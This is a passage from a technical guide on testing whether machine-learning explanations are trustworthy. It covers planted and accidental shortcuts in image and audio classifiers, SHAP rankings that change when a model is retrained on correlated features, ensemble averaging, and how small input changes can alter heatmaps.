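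Lapuschkin and colleagues explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the model and divides it among the pixels. The network's heatmap marked the horse and rider, but for some pictures the older classifier's heatmap marked the lower left corner, which contained a small tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed.

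The researchers then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the older classifier's decision but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps because they do not depend on the explanation method being right.

The tag was also fairly easy to find. If a fifth of the pictures have a tag, someone who looks at ten random heatmaps has an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag. If only one picture in a hundred has one, the chance is about 10%.

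### Planting shortcuts to test explanations

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations would help an engineer who receives a finished model and does not know that it uses a shortcut. They used three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on the pre-puberty images.

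To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they defined a spurious score. The score is the share of images that move into the signal's class when someone adds the signal, counting only images that lacked the signal and that the model had assigned to another class. If adding the tag moves 180 of 200 such X-rays into the pre-puberty class, the score is 180/200 = 0.90.

Adebayo and colleagues labelled a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. The experiments therefore cover only the clearest cases. A model that changed its prediction on 60 of 200 images would score 0.30 and fall into neither group, although a hospital would want to know about it.

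They compared the explanations of the two kinds of model in three ways:

- **Known signal:** how closely the spurious model's explanation of a tagged image matches an ideal one that marks only the tag. A high score is good.
- **Unknown signal:** how similar the two models' explanations are for images without the tag. A high score is bad, because the user sees nothing unusual.
- **False alarm:** how similar the two models' explanations are for tagged images. A high score is bad, because a normal model then looks as if it uses the tag.

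For heatmaps, they measured similarity with the visual index on which 1 means identical. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They tested plain gradients and three variants. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation drops negative signals as it works back through the network. The table shows the results for hand X-rays, with the tag first and the blur second.

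| Method | Known signal | Unknown signal | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.21 | 0.37, 0.28 | 0.51, 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.20 | 0.39, 0.29 | 0.55, 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67, 0.19 | 0.35, 0.24 | 0.53, 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81, 0.13 | 0.75, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.51 |

The heatmaps could confirm a visible shortcut that the user already suspected. Across the three tasks, the known-signal scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag and were similar for the stripes. For the blur they ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, so the heatmaps mostly failed to show it even when the researchers knew it was there.

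False alarms were common. Adebayo and colleagues compared the normal models' heatmaps of tagged images with the ideal map that marks only the tag, and found similarities between 0.41 and 0.81. On the dog pictures, plain gradients matched that ideal map slightly better for normal models (0.76) than for spurious ones (0.71). A heatmap that highlights a tag therefore does not prove that the model depends on the tag.

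The unknown-signal scores are harder to interpret. For three of the four methods, the similarity was weak, so the heatmaps of spurious and normal models differed even on images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the heatmaps would not alert a user. The scores alone do not establish this, but it is plausible, because a user has no second model to compare with and two normal models might differ just as much.

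They also tested two other kinds of explanation. One, TCAV, measures how sensitive the model's prediction of a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag". It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, had trouble detecting the blur, and raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. If nobody tested for the tag, the scores for the other concepts did not reveal it.

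The other kind ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. When the input image was tagged, a spurious model's top-ranked training images were more often tagged too. The user still has to choose a tagged image and notice the pattern. The share of top-ranked images from the correct class is a common measure of quality, but it can improve when the model uses the shortcut, which could give false confidence.

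### What 200 people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge dog breed classifiers. Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. All participants rated whether they would recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

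| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, which indicates indecision rather than rejection. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the model. Influential training images lowered the rating of the normal model as much as that of the spurious one, so they made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

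Explanations seem to work much better for confirming a shortcut that people already suspect than for making them suspect one. This may be why these results seem to conflict with the husky experiment, in which explanations made students less willing to trust a bad model. The shortcut in that experiment was large and easy to name, and nearly half of the students had mentioned snow before they saw any explanation.

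### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. In their test with artificial heatmaps, the unknown-signal measure could hardly distinguish heatmaps that marked the shortcut exactly, which scored 0.991, from random noise, which scored 0.996.

They proposed training a classifier to do the user's job of telling from explanations whether a model uses a shortcut. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then saw explanations from the remaining 60 models and guessed which kind each came from. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 0.5 is chance. The scores below are listed in order for a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise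 over the whole image.

| Explanation | Flat shapes | 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (Integrated Gradients) | 0.80, 0.83, 0.72 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89, 0.88, 0.80 | 0.68, 0.87, 0.70 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.72, 0.71, 0.74 | 0.60, 0.72, 0.57 |

All the scores were above chance. With the 3D shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on heatmaps of images that lacked the shortcut and belonged to unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see no obvious sign of the shortcut in those heatmaps.

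So the explanations contained information about the shortcut that people could not see. This is consistent with the user study, but it does not yet give an auditor a usable detector. The classifier had learned from 70 models with exactly the same planted flaw, and an auditor who could supply such models would already know the flaw. The images were also simple computer-generated shapes.

### Finding shortcuts by grouping heatmaps

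Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which computes heatmaps for a whole data set and groups similar ones. A person can then inspect a few clusters instead of thousands of pictures, and doesn't need examples of the flaw beforehand. For the older horse classifier, SpRAy produced four clusters: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding scenery. Whether hurdles count as a shortcut is a matter of judgment, because they are a sensible clue at a riding event but don't help identify a horse in a field.

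SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that had seemed sound. The researchers had padded the images to make them square, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The network used this border to recognise aeroplanes, and changing the padding strongly affected its output. People had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing the shortcut. Explanations can therefore reveal an unsuspected shortcut, at least when software compares many of them.

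Delzer and Bender found SpRAy much less dependable when few images break the pattern. It worked well when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background. In photographs of faces, the shortcut was a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling people. SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the bold-watermark group, but only six of them belonged there. They got no usable groups when the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the clusters by hand, and they doubt that someone who did not know the shortcut could have done the same.

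In some of these failures, SpRAy still found patterns that an auditor would want to know about. It grouped some tissue images by a black bar that appeared in only one class, and it grouped the blond-hair photographs by background colour. Delzer and Bender counted both results as errors because neither feature was the shortcut under study.

### Correcting a model that uses a shortcut

Delzer and Bender also compared five ways of repairing such a model:

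- **DFR** retrains the last layer on a small set with equal numbers from every combination of class and shortcut.
- **Group DRO** retrains the whole model with more weight on the combinations where it does worst.
- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** finds the same direction and penalises the model during retraining for responding to it.
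- **CFKD** alters each image until the model changes its answer, asks an expert whether the true class has changed, and adds the images where it has not to the training data.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four combinations with equal weight. In the second tissue set, only the cancerous samples came mostly from one hospital.

| Data set | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
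|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| Tissue, both classes skewed | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Tissue, one class skewed | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |

CFKD came first in six of nine cases, but the comparison favoured it in some respects. Bender helped to develop CFKD, and a model trained on balanced data served as the expert. DFR had to reuse images that the network had memorised, which DFR's developers advise against.

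The other four methods need someone to label which images contain the shortcut. When SpRAy supplied those labels for the follicles, RR-ClArC's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected model. A repair can also be incomplete. After CFKD, accuracy on the worst combination in the first tissue set was only 45.9%. The repaired model needs new explanations and the same checks as the original.

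### Coughs and silence

Shortcuts in sound are harder to spot because nobody can take in a recording at a glance. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) planted a shortcut by adding coughs to the "happy" clips in an emotional speech dataset. The model's AUC for "happy", which is the chance that it gives a random happy clip a higher score than a random clip of another emotion, rose from 0.761 to 0.943. The model had become worse at its real task while its test result improved, so a sudden jump in performance can be a reason to look for a shortcut.

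To explain a prediction, Bolaños and colleagues used a method similar to LIME that silences different parts of the clip. The explanations identified the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. They say that such explanations would reveal the problem to a developer who did not know about it. That is likely for coughs, which are audible and brief, but less likely for a shortcut such as background hiss, which lasts the whole recording. The cough also had some importance for a model trained on the original clips, which is another reason not to treat a highlighted feature as proof.

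Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for shortcuts that nobody had planted. They removed the speech from five widely used clinical speech datasets and trained classifiers on the remaining silence. On TORGO, a dataset for detecting the speech disorder dysarthria, one type of classifier had an F1 of 0.90 on silence and 0.87 on full recordings. On a dataset of people who stutter, a classifier could identify where the recording took place from silence alone, with an F1 of 0.89.

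The evidence is stronger for some of the five sets than for others. On one of the two Parkinson's sets, F1 fell from 0.74 on full recordings to 0.46 on silence, as expected if speech matters. On the depression set, F1 was 0.74 on both, but about 76% of the participants were not depressed, so answering "not depressed" every time would give roughly 0.66. TORGO has only 15 speakers, which leaves about three for testing. Its silences may also contain breathing, which dysarthria can affect.

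Jouaiti and Ma also computed Shapley values for TORGO and found that the most important features concerned loudness, which depends partly on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. They equalised the loudness and retrained. The explanation for full recordings then featured properties of the voice, which look like much better medical reasons. Yet a classifier trained on silence alone still had an F1 of 0.92. A shortcut was therefore probably still available, and the more plausible explanation did not reveal it, though this does not prove that the full-recording model used one.

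### A procedure for checking

These results suggest testing the model directly before reading its explanations:

1. **List the suspected shortcuts.** People who collected the data can say which hospitals, devices, backgrounds, borders or text marks go with which answers. Clusters of heatmaps can add candidates.
2. **Add each one to inputs that lack it, and remove it from inputs that have it.** Make an irrelevant edit of the same size as a control, such as pasting in a blank patch, because any edit can disturb a model.
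3. **Measure the change in output.** Calculate the spurious score, and record changes in probability too, since a model can rely partly on a shortcut without changing its answer. With 180 of 200 images moved, the true score is probably between 0.85 and 0.93. With 18 of 20, it could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.97.
4. **Read the explanations.** Choose inputs that contain the suspected feature, and ask for the explanation of the class it goes with.

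Some shortcuts, such as a scanner's characteristic noise, are hard to add or remove. In those cases, the reviewer can remove the real evidence instead, as Jouaiti and Ma did with speech, and see whether the model still performs well. The reviewer can also compare the model's accuracy when the shortcut points to the right answer with its accuracy when the shortcut points to the wrong one.

If adding or removing the feature changes the output and the explanation highlights it, the explanation is probably right and the model needs repair. If the output changes but the explanation leaves the feature out, the explanation is missing something important. If the explanation highlights the feature but the output doesn't change, the highlight is probably a false alarm.

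All of these steps can miss a shortcut that nobody has listed. The best protection is to test the model on data from a source not used in training, such as another hospital, where the accidental pattern is less likely to hold.

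## Checking whether retraining the model changes the explanation

Training a model usually involves random choices, such as the model's starting values or the data used at each step, and a number called the random seed fixes those choices. Two seeds can produce models that are about equally accurate but rely on different features. An explanation that is faithful to one model may be wrong about the other.

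*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a lender whose model uses two strongly correlated inputs, income and debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes to debt payments). When the model is trained with one random seed, SHAP ranks income first and the refusal letter cites insufficient income. With another seed, SHAP ranks debt-to-income ratio first and the letter cites excessive debt. The applicant, the training data and the type of model are the same both times.

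Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. According to *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), Leo Breiman coined the term in 2001 for the many models that can perform well on the same task, and noted that their feature attributions varied.

### Why correlated features trade places

Suppose the lender rescales income and debt so that the average is 0 and higher is better, so a high debt input means light debts. An income-heavy model computes 3 × income + 1 × debt, and a debt-heavy model computes 1 × income + 3 × debt. If the two inputs were always equal, each applicant would get the same score from both models. For example, someone 2 units below average on both inputs would score −8. But the income-heavy model's attributions would be −6 for income and −2 for debt, while the debt-heavy model's would be −2 for income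 and −6 for debt.

Real inputs are never perfectly correlated, so the data contain some evidence about which model is better, but it can be weak. If the inputs vary equally and have a correlation of 0.9, the two models' scores still correlate at 0.97. For a linear model, Caraker and colleagues give a formula in which the uncertainty about the difference between two weights, measured as a variance, is proportional to 1/(n(1 − ρ)), where n is the number of examples and ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.9, the lender needs ten times as many examples as with uncorrelated inputs to measure the difference equally well. More data therefore helps if one feature matters more than the other. If both matter exactly equally, more data brings their attributions closer together, but which one is slightly higher is still random.

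Some types of model make the problem worse. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that when an early tree uses one of several correlated features, later trees become more likely to use it too. If the first tree splits on income, the remaining errors give income a slight advantage over debt, so later trees tend to split on income again. A single model with about 15,000 trees gave less reproducible attributions than any other approach they tested, so a bigger model does not solve the problem. Random forests train their trees separately and spread importance more evenly.

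Retraining usually changes feature rankings most below the top positions. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared 100 models of credit card default. The credit limit was the most important feature in 96 of them and the second most important in the other four. One feature describing repayment status had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

### Faithful, stable and complete

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of correlated features by overall importance can have all three of these properties:

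- **Faithful:** the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it more importance.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

"Complete" here has nothing to do with SHAP's scores adding up to the output. The proof takes four steps:

1. Take two models, one that gives income more importance and one that gives debt more importance.
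2. A complete ranking must put one feature first. Suppose it is income.
3. A stable ranking must then put income first for the debt-heavy model too.
4. A ranking that is faithful to the debt-heavy model must put debt first, which is a contradiction. Starting with debt in step 2 leads to the same contradiction with the income-heavy model.

The authors also verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. They call the proof "deliberately simple", and it relies mostly on the premise that models with opposite rankings exist. Correlation makes this likely but does not guarantee it. In real data on 32,581 loans from the lending company Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age was about three times as important. The theorem also doesn't show how often rankings change. One model in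 a thousand with the opposite ranking is enough for the proof, but would hardly matter to a lender.

Caraker and colleagues need two further assumptions to show that the order is a coin flip: the features are interchangeable in the data, and the training procedure favours neither. Some real features come close to meeting these conditions. In a data set of 569 breast tumours, measurements of perimeter and area had a correlation of 0.98. Their flip rate, which is how often retraining reverses the order of a pair, was 48%, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

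It is unclear how different two features must be for their ranking to stay the same when the model is retrained. In one of the paper's simulations at a correlation of 0.9, features whose effects differed by 0.2 had a flip rate of 48%. In another with the same correlation and difference, their ranking never changed.

### How far one feature can overshadow another

For boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues also derive a formula for how much more importance the feature chosen first receives. Once the model has used income, the only new information in the debt input is the part that income does not predict, which is a share 1 − ρ² of its variance. In their derivation, the first feature receives a share 1/(2 − ρ²) of the splits and the other receives (1 − ρ²)/(2 − ρ²). With 100 splits and ρ = 0.9, that is 84 for income and 16 for debt. Dividing one by the other gives

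importance of the first feature / importance of the other = 1/(1 − ρ²)

The ratio is 2.8 at ρ = 0.8 and 5.3 at ρ = 0.9.

Unlike the core theorem, this result depends on a simplified account of training. It assumes that every feature in a group is equally correlated with the others, that SHAP importance is proportional to the number of splits, and that a single split captures all of a feature's useful information. The last assumption is clearly wrong for small trees, because a single split only separates high values from low ones. This captures at most 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature.

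The authors therefore correct the formula to 1/(1 − αρ²), where α is the share captured. The best fit to their experiments with single-split trees was α = 0.60. The table compares both formulas with the measured ratios of split counts.

| Correlation | Original formula | Corrected formula | Measured, single-split trees | Measured, trees 3 levels deep | Measured, trees 6 levels deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
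| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.95 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.18 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

The correction works well for single-split trees at high correlations. It misses the pattern in deeper trees, where the ratio depends much less on the correlation. The measured ratio can fall above or below the value the original formula gives, so the formula is neither an upper nor a lower limit. Caraker and colleagues describe their quantitative results as order-of-magnitude predictions, so a reviewer would need to measure a particular model to know how lopsided it is.

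### How common the problem is

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public data sets and looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in either direction. They called a data set unstable if at least one such pair had a flip rate above 10%, meaning at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the rest. Of the 77 data sets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

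A swap between two features that barely matter was enough for a data set to count toward the 68%. A data set with many features also has many pairs, so there are many chances for at least one to cross the threshold. These figures therefore don't mean that the most important feature changed in that many data sets, although the paper's introduction suggests it did.

The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound because a test with 20 models often misses an unstable pair. It calculates that the survey would detect a pair with a true flip rate of 10% only 32% of the time, and one with a rate of 15% about 60% of the time. But a pair with a true rate of 5% also has a 7.5% chance of being wrongly counted as unstable, so a data set with 100 such pairs would produce seven or eight false alarms on average. The survey shows that some instability is common, but it does not measure how often instability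 affects the reasons people read.

Two of the paper's simulations suggest that poor training data makes the problem worse. Both used 30 models for each setting and ten features in two correlated groups, which gives 20 pairs of features within groups.

| Training data | Correlation within groups | Unstable pairs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal classes | 0.8 | 7 |
| Classes split 1:3 | 0.8 | 19 |
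| Classes split 1:5 | 0.8 | 20 |
| No missing values | 0.9 | 12 |
| 5% missing, depending on other features | 0.9 | 17 |
| 5% missing, depending on the missing values themselves | 0.9 | 18 |
| 10% missing at random | 0.9 | 20 |

In both cases, the likely reason is that with less information about the rarer class or the missing values, more models fit the data about equally well. The SMOTE experiments showed a separate problem, in which small input changes altered the explanations of a single model. The simulations do not show how much imbalance matters in real data, where one feature in a pair is often clearly more useful.

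In another simulation, closer to the lender's situation, Caraker and colleagues generated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model SHAP was explaining.

### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose training many models with different seeds, computing SHAP importance for each and averaging the results. They call this method DASH, for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. If income ranks first in half of the models and debt-to-income ratio in the other half, their averages are about equal and the lender reports a tie. Averaging therefore gives up completeness. In its refusal letter, the lender names income and debt-to-income ratio jointly as the main risk factors.

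In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate within groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. Repeatedly resampling the SHAP values of a single model left it at 18.8%, because resampling cannot show what other models would have learned. On the breast tumour data, the authors' other paper scored how well rankings agreed between repeated runs, with 1 as perfect agreement. Explaining the single best model each time scored 0.376, while DASH, which in its full form also selects models that use different features, scored 0.925. Plain averaging over seeds scored about 0.86, so it provides most of the benefit.

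Averages are almost never exactly equal, so the lender needs a rule for declaring a tie. The paper uses a pairwise Z-test. For each of M models, subtract the importance of one feature from that of the other, then compute

Z = |mean difference| / (standard deviation of the differences / √M)

Suppose five models give differences between income and debt of +0.14, −0.05, +0.12, −0.08 and +0.07. The mean is 0.04, the standard deviation is 0.10, and Z is 0.04/(0.10/√5) = 0.9. In the paper, a pair is unresolved if Z is below 1.96, so income and debt would count as tied for now. With only five models, the conventional cutoff is higher, about 2.8.

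A second formula estimates how many models the lender would need to put the pair in the right order:

M = 2.71σ²/Δ²

Here Δ is the true average difference and σ is its standard deviation from model to model. The number 2.71 is the square of 1.645, which allows a 5% chance that the averages come out in the wrong order. With σ = 0.10 and Δ = 0.04, the formula gives 2.71 × 0.01/0.0016 = 16.9, so the lender needs 17 models. This number depends heavily on Δ, which the lender can estimate only roughly from five models. If Δ were 0.02, the lender would need 68.

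Seventeen models would probably still fail the Z-test, because the expected value of Z is only 1.65. It takes about 25 models to raise the expected value to 2, and about 49 to have an 80% chance of passing. The test needs more models because it requires strong evidence that there is any difference, while the formula only controls how often the averaged order is wrong. A lender that plans to name one feature as more important should use the larger number.

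Caraker and colleagues also say that a pair with Z above 1.96 has a stable ranking, with a flip rate of at most about 2.5%. This is wrong for explanations of a single model. By their own formula, the flip rate depends on Z/√M, which in this example stays at 0.4 however many models the lender trains. Training enough models would raise Z above 1.96 and establish that income matters more on average, but about 34% of single models would still rank debt above income.

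Nearly tied features can need very large ensembles. For the perimeter and area of breast tumours, the formula gives about 120 models. Averages over 25 models still had a flip rate of 30%. The paper reports a flip rate of zero for averages over 50 models, but the study trained only 50 models in total, so there was probably only one such average.

Dropping one of two correlated features before training also removes the instability, but it changes the model's predictions and may discard useful information. Changing the attribution method is unlikely to help. On the tumour data, 41% of all feature pairs were unstable with SHAP, compared with 91% for permutation importance, which scores a feature by shuffling its values and measuring the loss of accuracy.

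### Whether SHAP is at fault

SHAP may still have explained every model correctly, with the income-heavy model relying more on income and the debt-heavy model relying more on debt. The mistake would then be to treat an explanation of one model as a fact about borrowers. Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP correctly computes Shapley values for each model.

Balfaqih and Arief (2026) provide evidence for the objection in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*. They trained several types of model to predict whether medical shipments travelled by air or by land and sea. For each type, they compared the five most important features across 20 retrainings, each on a different random 80% of the data. They scored the similarity of two lists by dividing the number of shared features by the number that appeared in either list. Two lists of five score 0.67 if they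 share four features and 0.25 if they share two. The average score was 0.80 for boosted trees, 0.76 for a random forest and 0.38 for their baseline neural network.

Balfaqih and Arief then ran a deletion test. Replacing the five features that SHAP ranked highest with their averages changed the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for five random features. They conclude that the disagreements reflect real differences between the models. The test shows that SHAP found features the models used, but it is weaker evidence about the order within the top five, where much of the disagreement could lie. A more direct test would delete one model's top features from another model's inputs. If the models rely on different features, the other model's predictions should change less.

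Explanations differ even more between models of different types. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared SHAP rankings from models that gave the same yes-or-no predictions, using 24 data sets. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, and the low agreement was mainly between types, such as trees and linear models. Two models can both predict that a borrower will default but give different probabilities, and SHAP can reflect that difference without being wrong about either model.

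The objection changes which explanation people should use. An applicant who asks why the lender refused the loan is asking about the model that made the decision. If that was the income-heavy model, an explanation averaged over 25 others describes models that had no part in the decision. The same applies to discrimination audits. Caraker and colleagues warn that a single-model SHAP audit may flag postcode as a stand-in for race when the model is trained with one seed and miss it with another. But the two models may actually differ in how much they use postcode, and an average could hide how much the deployed model relies on it. Auditors of a deployed model should explain that model and repeat the audit after each retraining.

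Averaging is better for questions about what this kind of model tends to learn from the data, such as which features to study further. But a stable average does not show that a feature causes default.

The lender can avoid the conflict by deploying the average of its models' scores. Shapley values are additive, so if the reference data are the same, averaging an applicant's signed SHAP values over the models gives exactly the explanation of the averaged score. The lender can instead keep the single model and report the total for each group of correlated features. In the example with equal inputs, income and debt together contribute −8 in both models. That total is faithful to whichever model made the decision and stays the same after retraining. The lender gives up only the separate contributions of income and debt.

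Even if we accept the objection, the instability can still harm the applicant. Suppose the applicant pays off enough debt to improve the debt input by 1 unit, with no change in income. This adds 1 point to the score under the income-heavy model and 3 points under the debt-heavy one. If the lender retrains the model before the applicant returns, advice based on a faithful explanation of the old model may no longer be good.

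### Retraining or the explainer's own sampling

SHAP's attributions can also change with the reference sample while the model stays the same, as the intensive care study showed. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared this variation with the variation from retraining. They changed the training seed while keeping the explainer's settings fixed, then kept one trained model and changed the seed that selects SHAP's reference data. They made five runs of each kind, with 100 reference examples, on four data sets and five types of model.

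Retraining generally mattered more than the explainer's sampling on the two small data sets (392 and 988 cases) and less on the two large ones (about 45,000 cases each). One would expect this if more training data leaves fewer equally good models to choose from, while the explainer still uses only 100 reference examples. But some models didn't follow the pattern, and four data sets are too few to establish that size is the cause.

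Sampling can change even the top-ranked feature. The table shows how often this happened for a fixed FT-Transformer, a type of neural network.

| Data set | Cases explained | Pairs of runs with different leading features | Cases whose leading feature changed in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

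On Give Me Some Credit, a data set about serious late payment, the top three features differed in 49% of the pairs of runs. Using 1,600 reference examples instead of 100 reduced this to 19%. Replacing the random examples with cluster averages also made repeated runs agree, but the explanations often differed from those computed with the full training data. Hwang and colleagues open their paper with a more alarming case from German Credit, in which two explanations for the same applicant had no top-three features in common, although the model predicted a bad credit risk with 94% confidence. That case is unusual; for the median applicant in the same data, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

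The researchers did not perfectly separate the sources of variation, because the software's seed does not always control which combinations of features SHAP samples. This should not affect the result for Give Me Some Credit, which has only ten features. The researchers could evaluate all 1,024 combinations, so the variation there must come mainly from the reference data.

Caraker and colleagues found that retraining had a much larger effect when they used the breast tumour data. Changing the reference sample while keeping the neural network fixed made 11% of feature pairs unstable, whereas retraining the network made 87% unstable. The two studies are compatible because the tumour data set is small, and Caraker and colleagues ranked features by their average importance over many cases, which cancels much of the sampling noise that affects an explanation for one person.

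A reviewer should therefore first rerun the explainer as described in the data checks, because this usually takes less computation than retraining. Once the leading features stop changing between reruns, the reviewer can retrain the model with at least five seeds and explain the same cases with the same reference data. The cases should stay the same because changing them can add instability. When Caraker and colleagues used a different test set for each tumour model, 37% of feature pairs were unstable, compared with 23% when they used the same test set for every model.

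Changing the seed is a useful test only if training involves random choices. Some boosted-tree software makes none unless the developer tells it to sample rows or features, and Caraker and colleagues got 50 identical rankings from 50 seeds without such sampling. When they trained on different random 80% samples of the data instead, 45 feature pairs became unstable. For neural networks, the reviewer should change both the starting weights and the order of the training data. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that changing the starting weights produced fewer near-optimal models than other sources of randomness, but those models often had markedly different attributions, even for inputs they classified the same way.

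## Checking whether small input changes alter the explanation

The next check keeps the model fixed, because retraining can itself change the explanation, and alters the input by an amount that should not matter, such as a rounding difference in a loan applicant's income or faint noise in a photograph. If the prediction changes, the model is not robust at that input. If only the explanation changes, the explanation method may be at fault, or the model may have reached the same prediction in a different way.

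### The same answer with a different explanation

*Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019) was an early demonstration that small input changes can alter an explanation. According to Subhash and colleagues, Ghorbani's team searched step by step for a barely visible change to an image that kept the predicted label but changed the explanation as much as possible. One version of the search made the highest-scoring pixels look unimportant, another raised the scores of a region the attacker had picked, and a third shifted the centre of the heatmap. In a medical scan, such a change could draw a doctor's attention away from a malignant tumour, even though the scan looked unaltered and the predicted diagnosis stayed the same.

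A formula with one input shows how a small input change can alter the explanation while barely changing the score. Suppose the score is 3 × income + 0.01 × sin(1000 × income). The second term never adds or subtracts more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −10 and +10, so the slope of the whole formula swings between −7 and 13. If income rises by about 0.003, the score changes by less than 0.01, while a gradient explanation can go from 13 to −7. The first value implies that more income raises the score steeply, and the second that more income lowers it.

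Each slope is correct at its own point, but both mislead an applicant because real incomes change by much more than the tiny amounts a slope describes. If income rises by 0.5, the score rises by about 1.5, the same as with a steady slope of 3.

### Limiting how fast an explanation can change

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast an explanation's scores can change as the input changes. The scores can move by at most L times the distance the input moves. If L is 2.5 and the input moves by 0.1, the scores can move by at most 0.25.

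The bound on a model's output can be very different from the bound on its gradient. In the ripple formula, the output's bound is 13 and the gradient's is 10,000. A model can therefore give steady predictions even when its gradients change sharply.

The sensitivity measure from Yeh and colleagues limits the largest change in the explanation within a small region of inputs. Subhash and colleagues point out that this still allows a sudden jump inside the region, whereas a Lipschitz bound does not. Both are worst-case measures, so one odd point can determine the result. An average over random input changes describes typical behaviour better, but it can hide the rare change an attacker would look for.

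### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta and colleagues use averages in their Explanation Reliability Index, which covers four kinds of change:

- **Input noise:** they add small random noise to the input.
- **Redundant features:** they add a near-copy of a feature, such as height in inches beside height in centimetres, and check that the explanation stays consistent when they merge the two.
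- **Model updates:** they compare explanations from successive stages of training or from new random seeds.
- **Shifts in the data:** they compare average explanations before and after a mild change in the population, or explanations at consecutive time steps.

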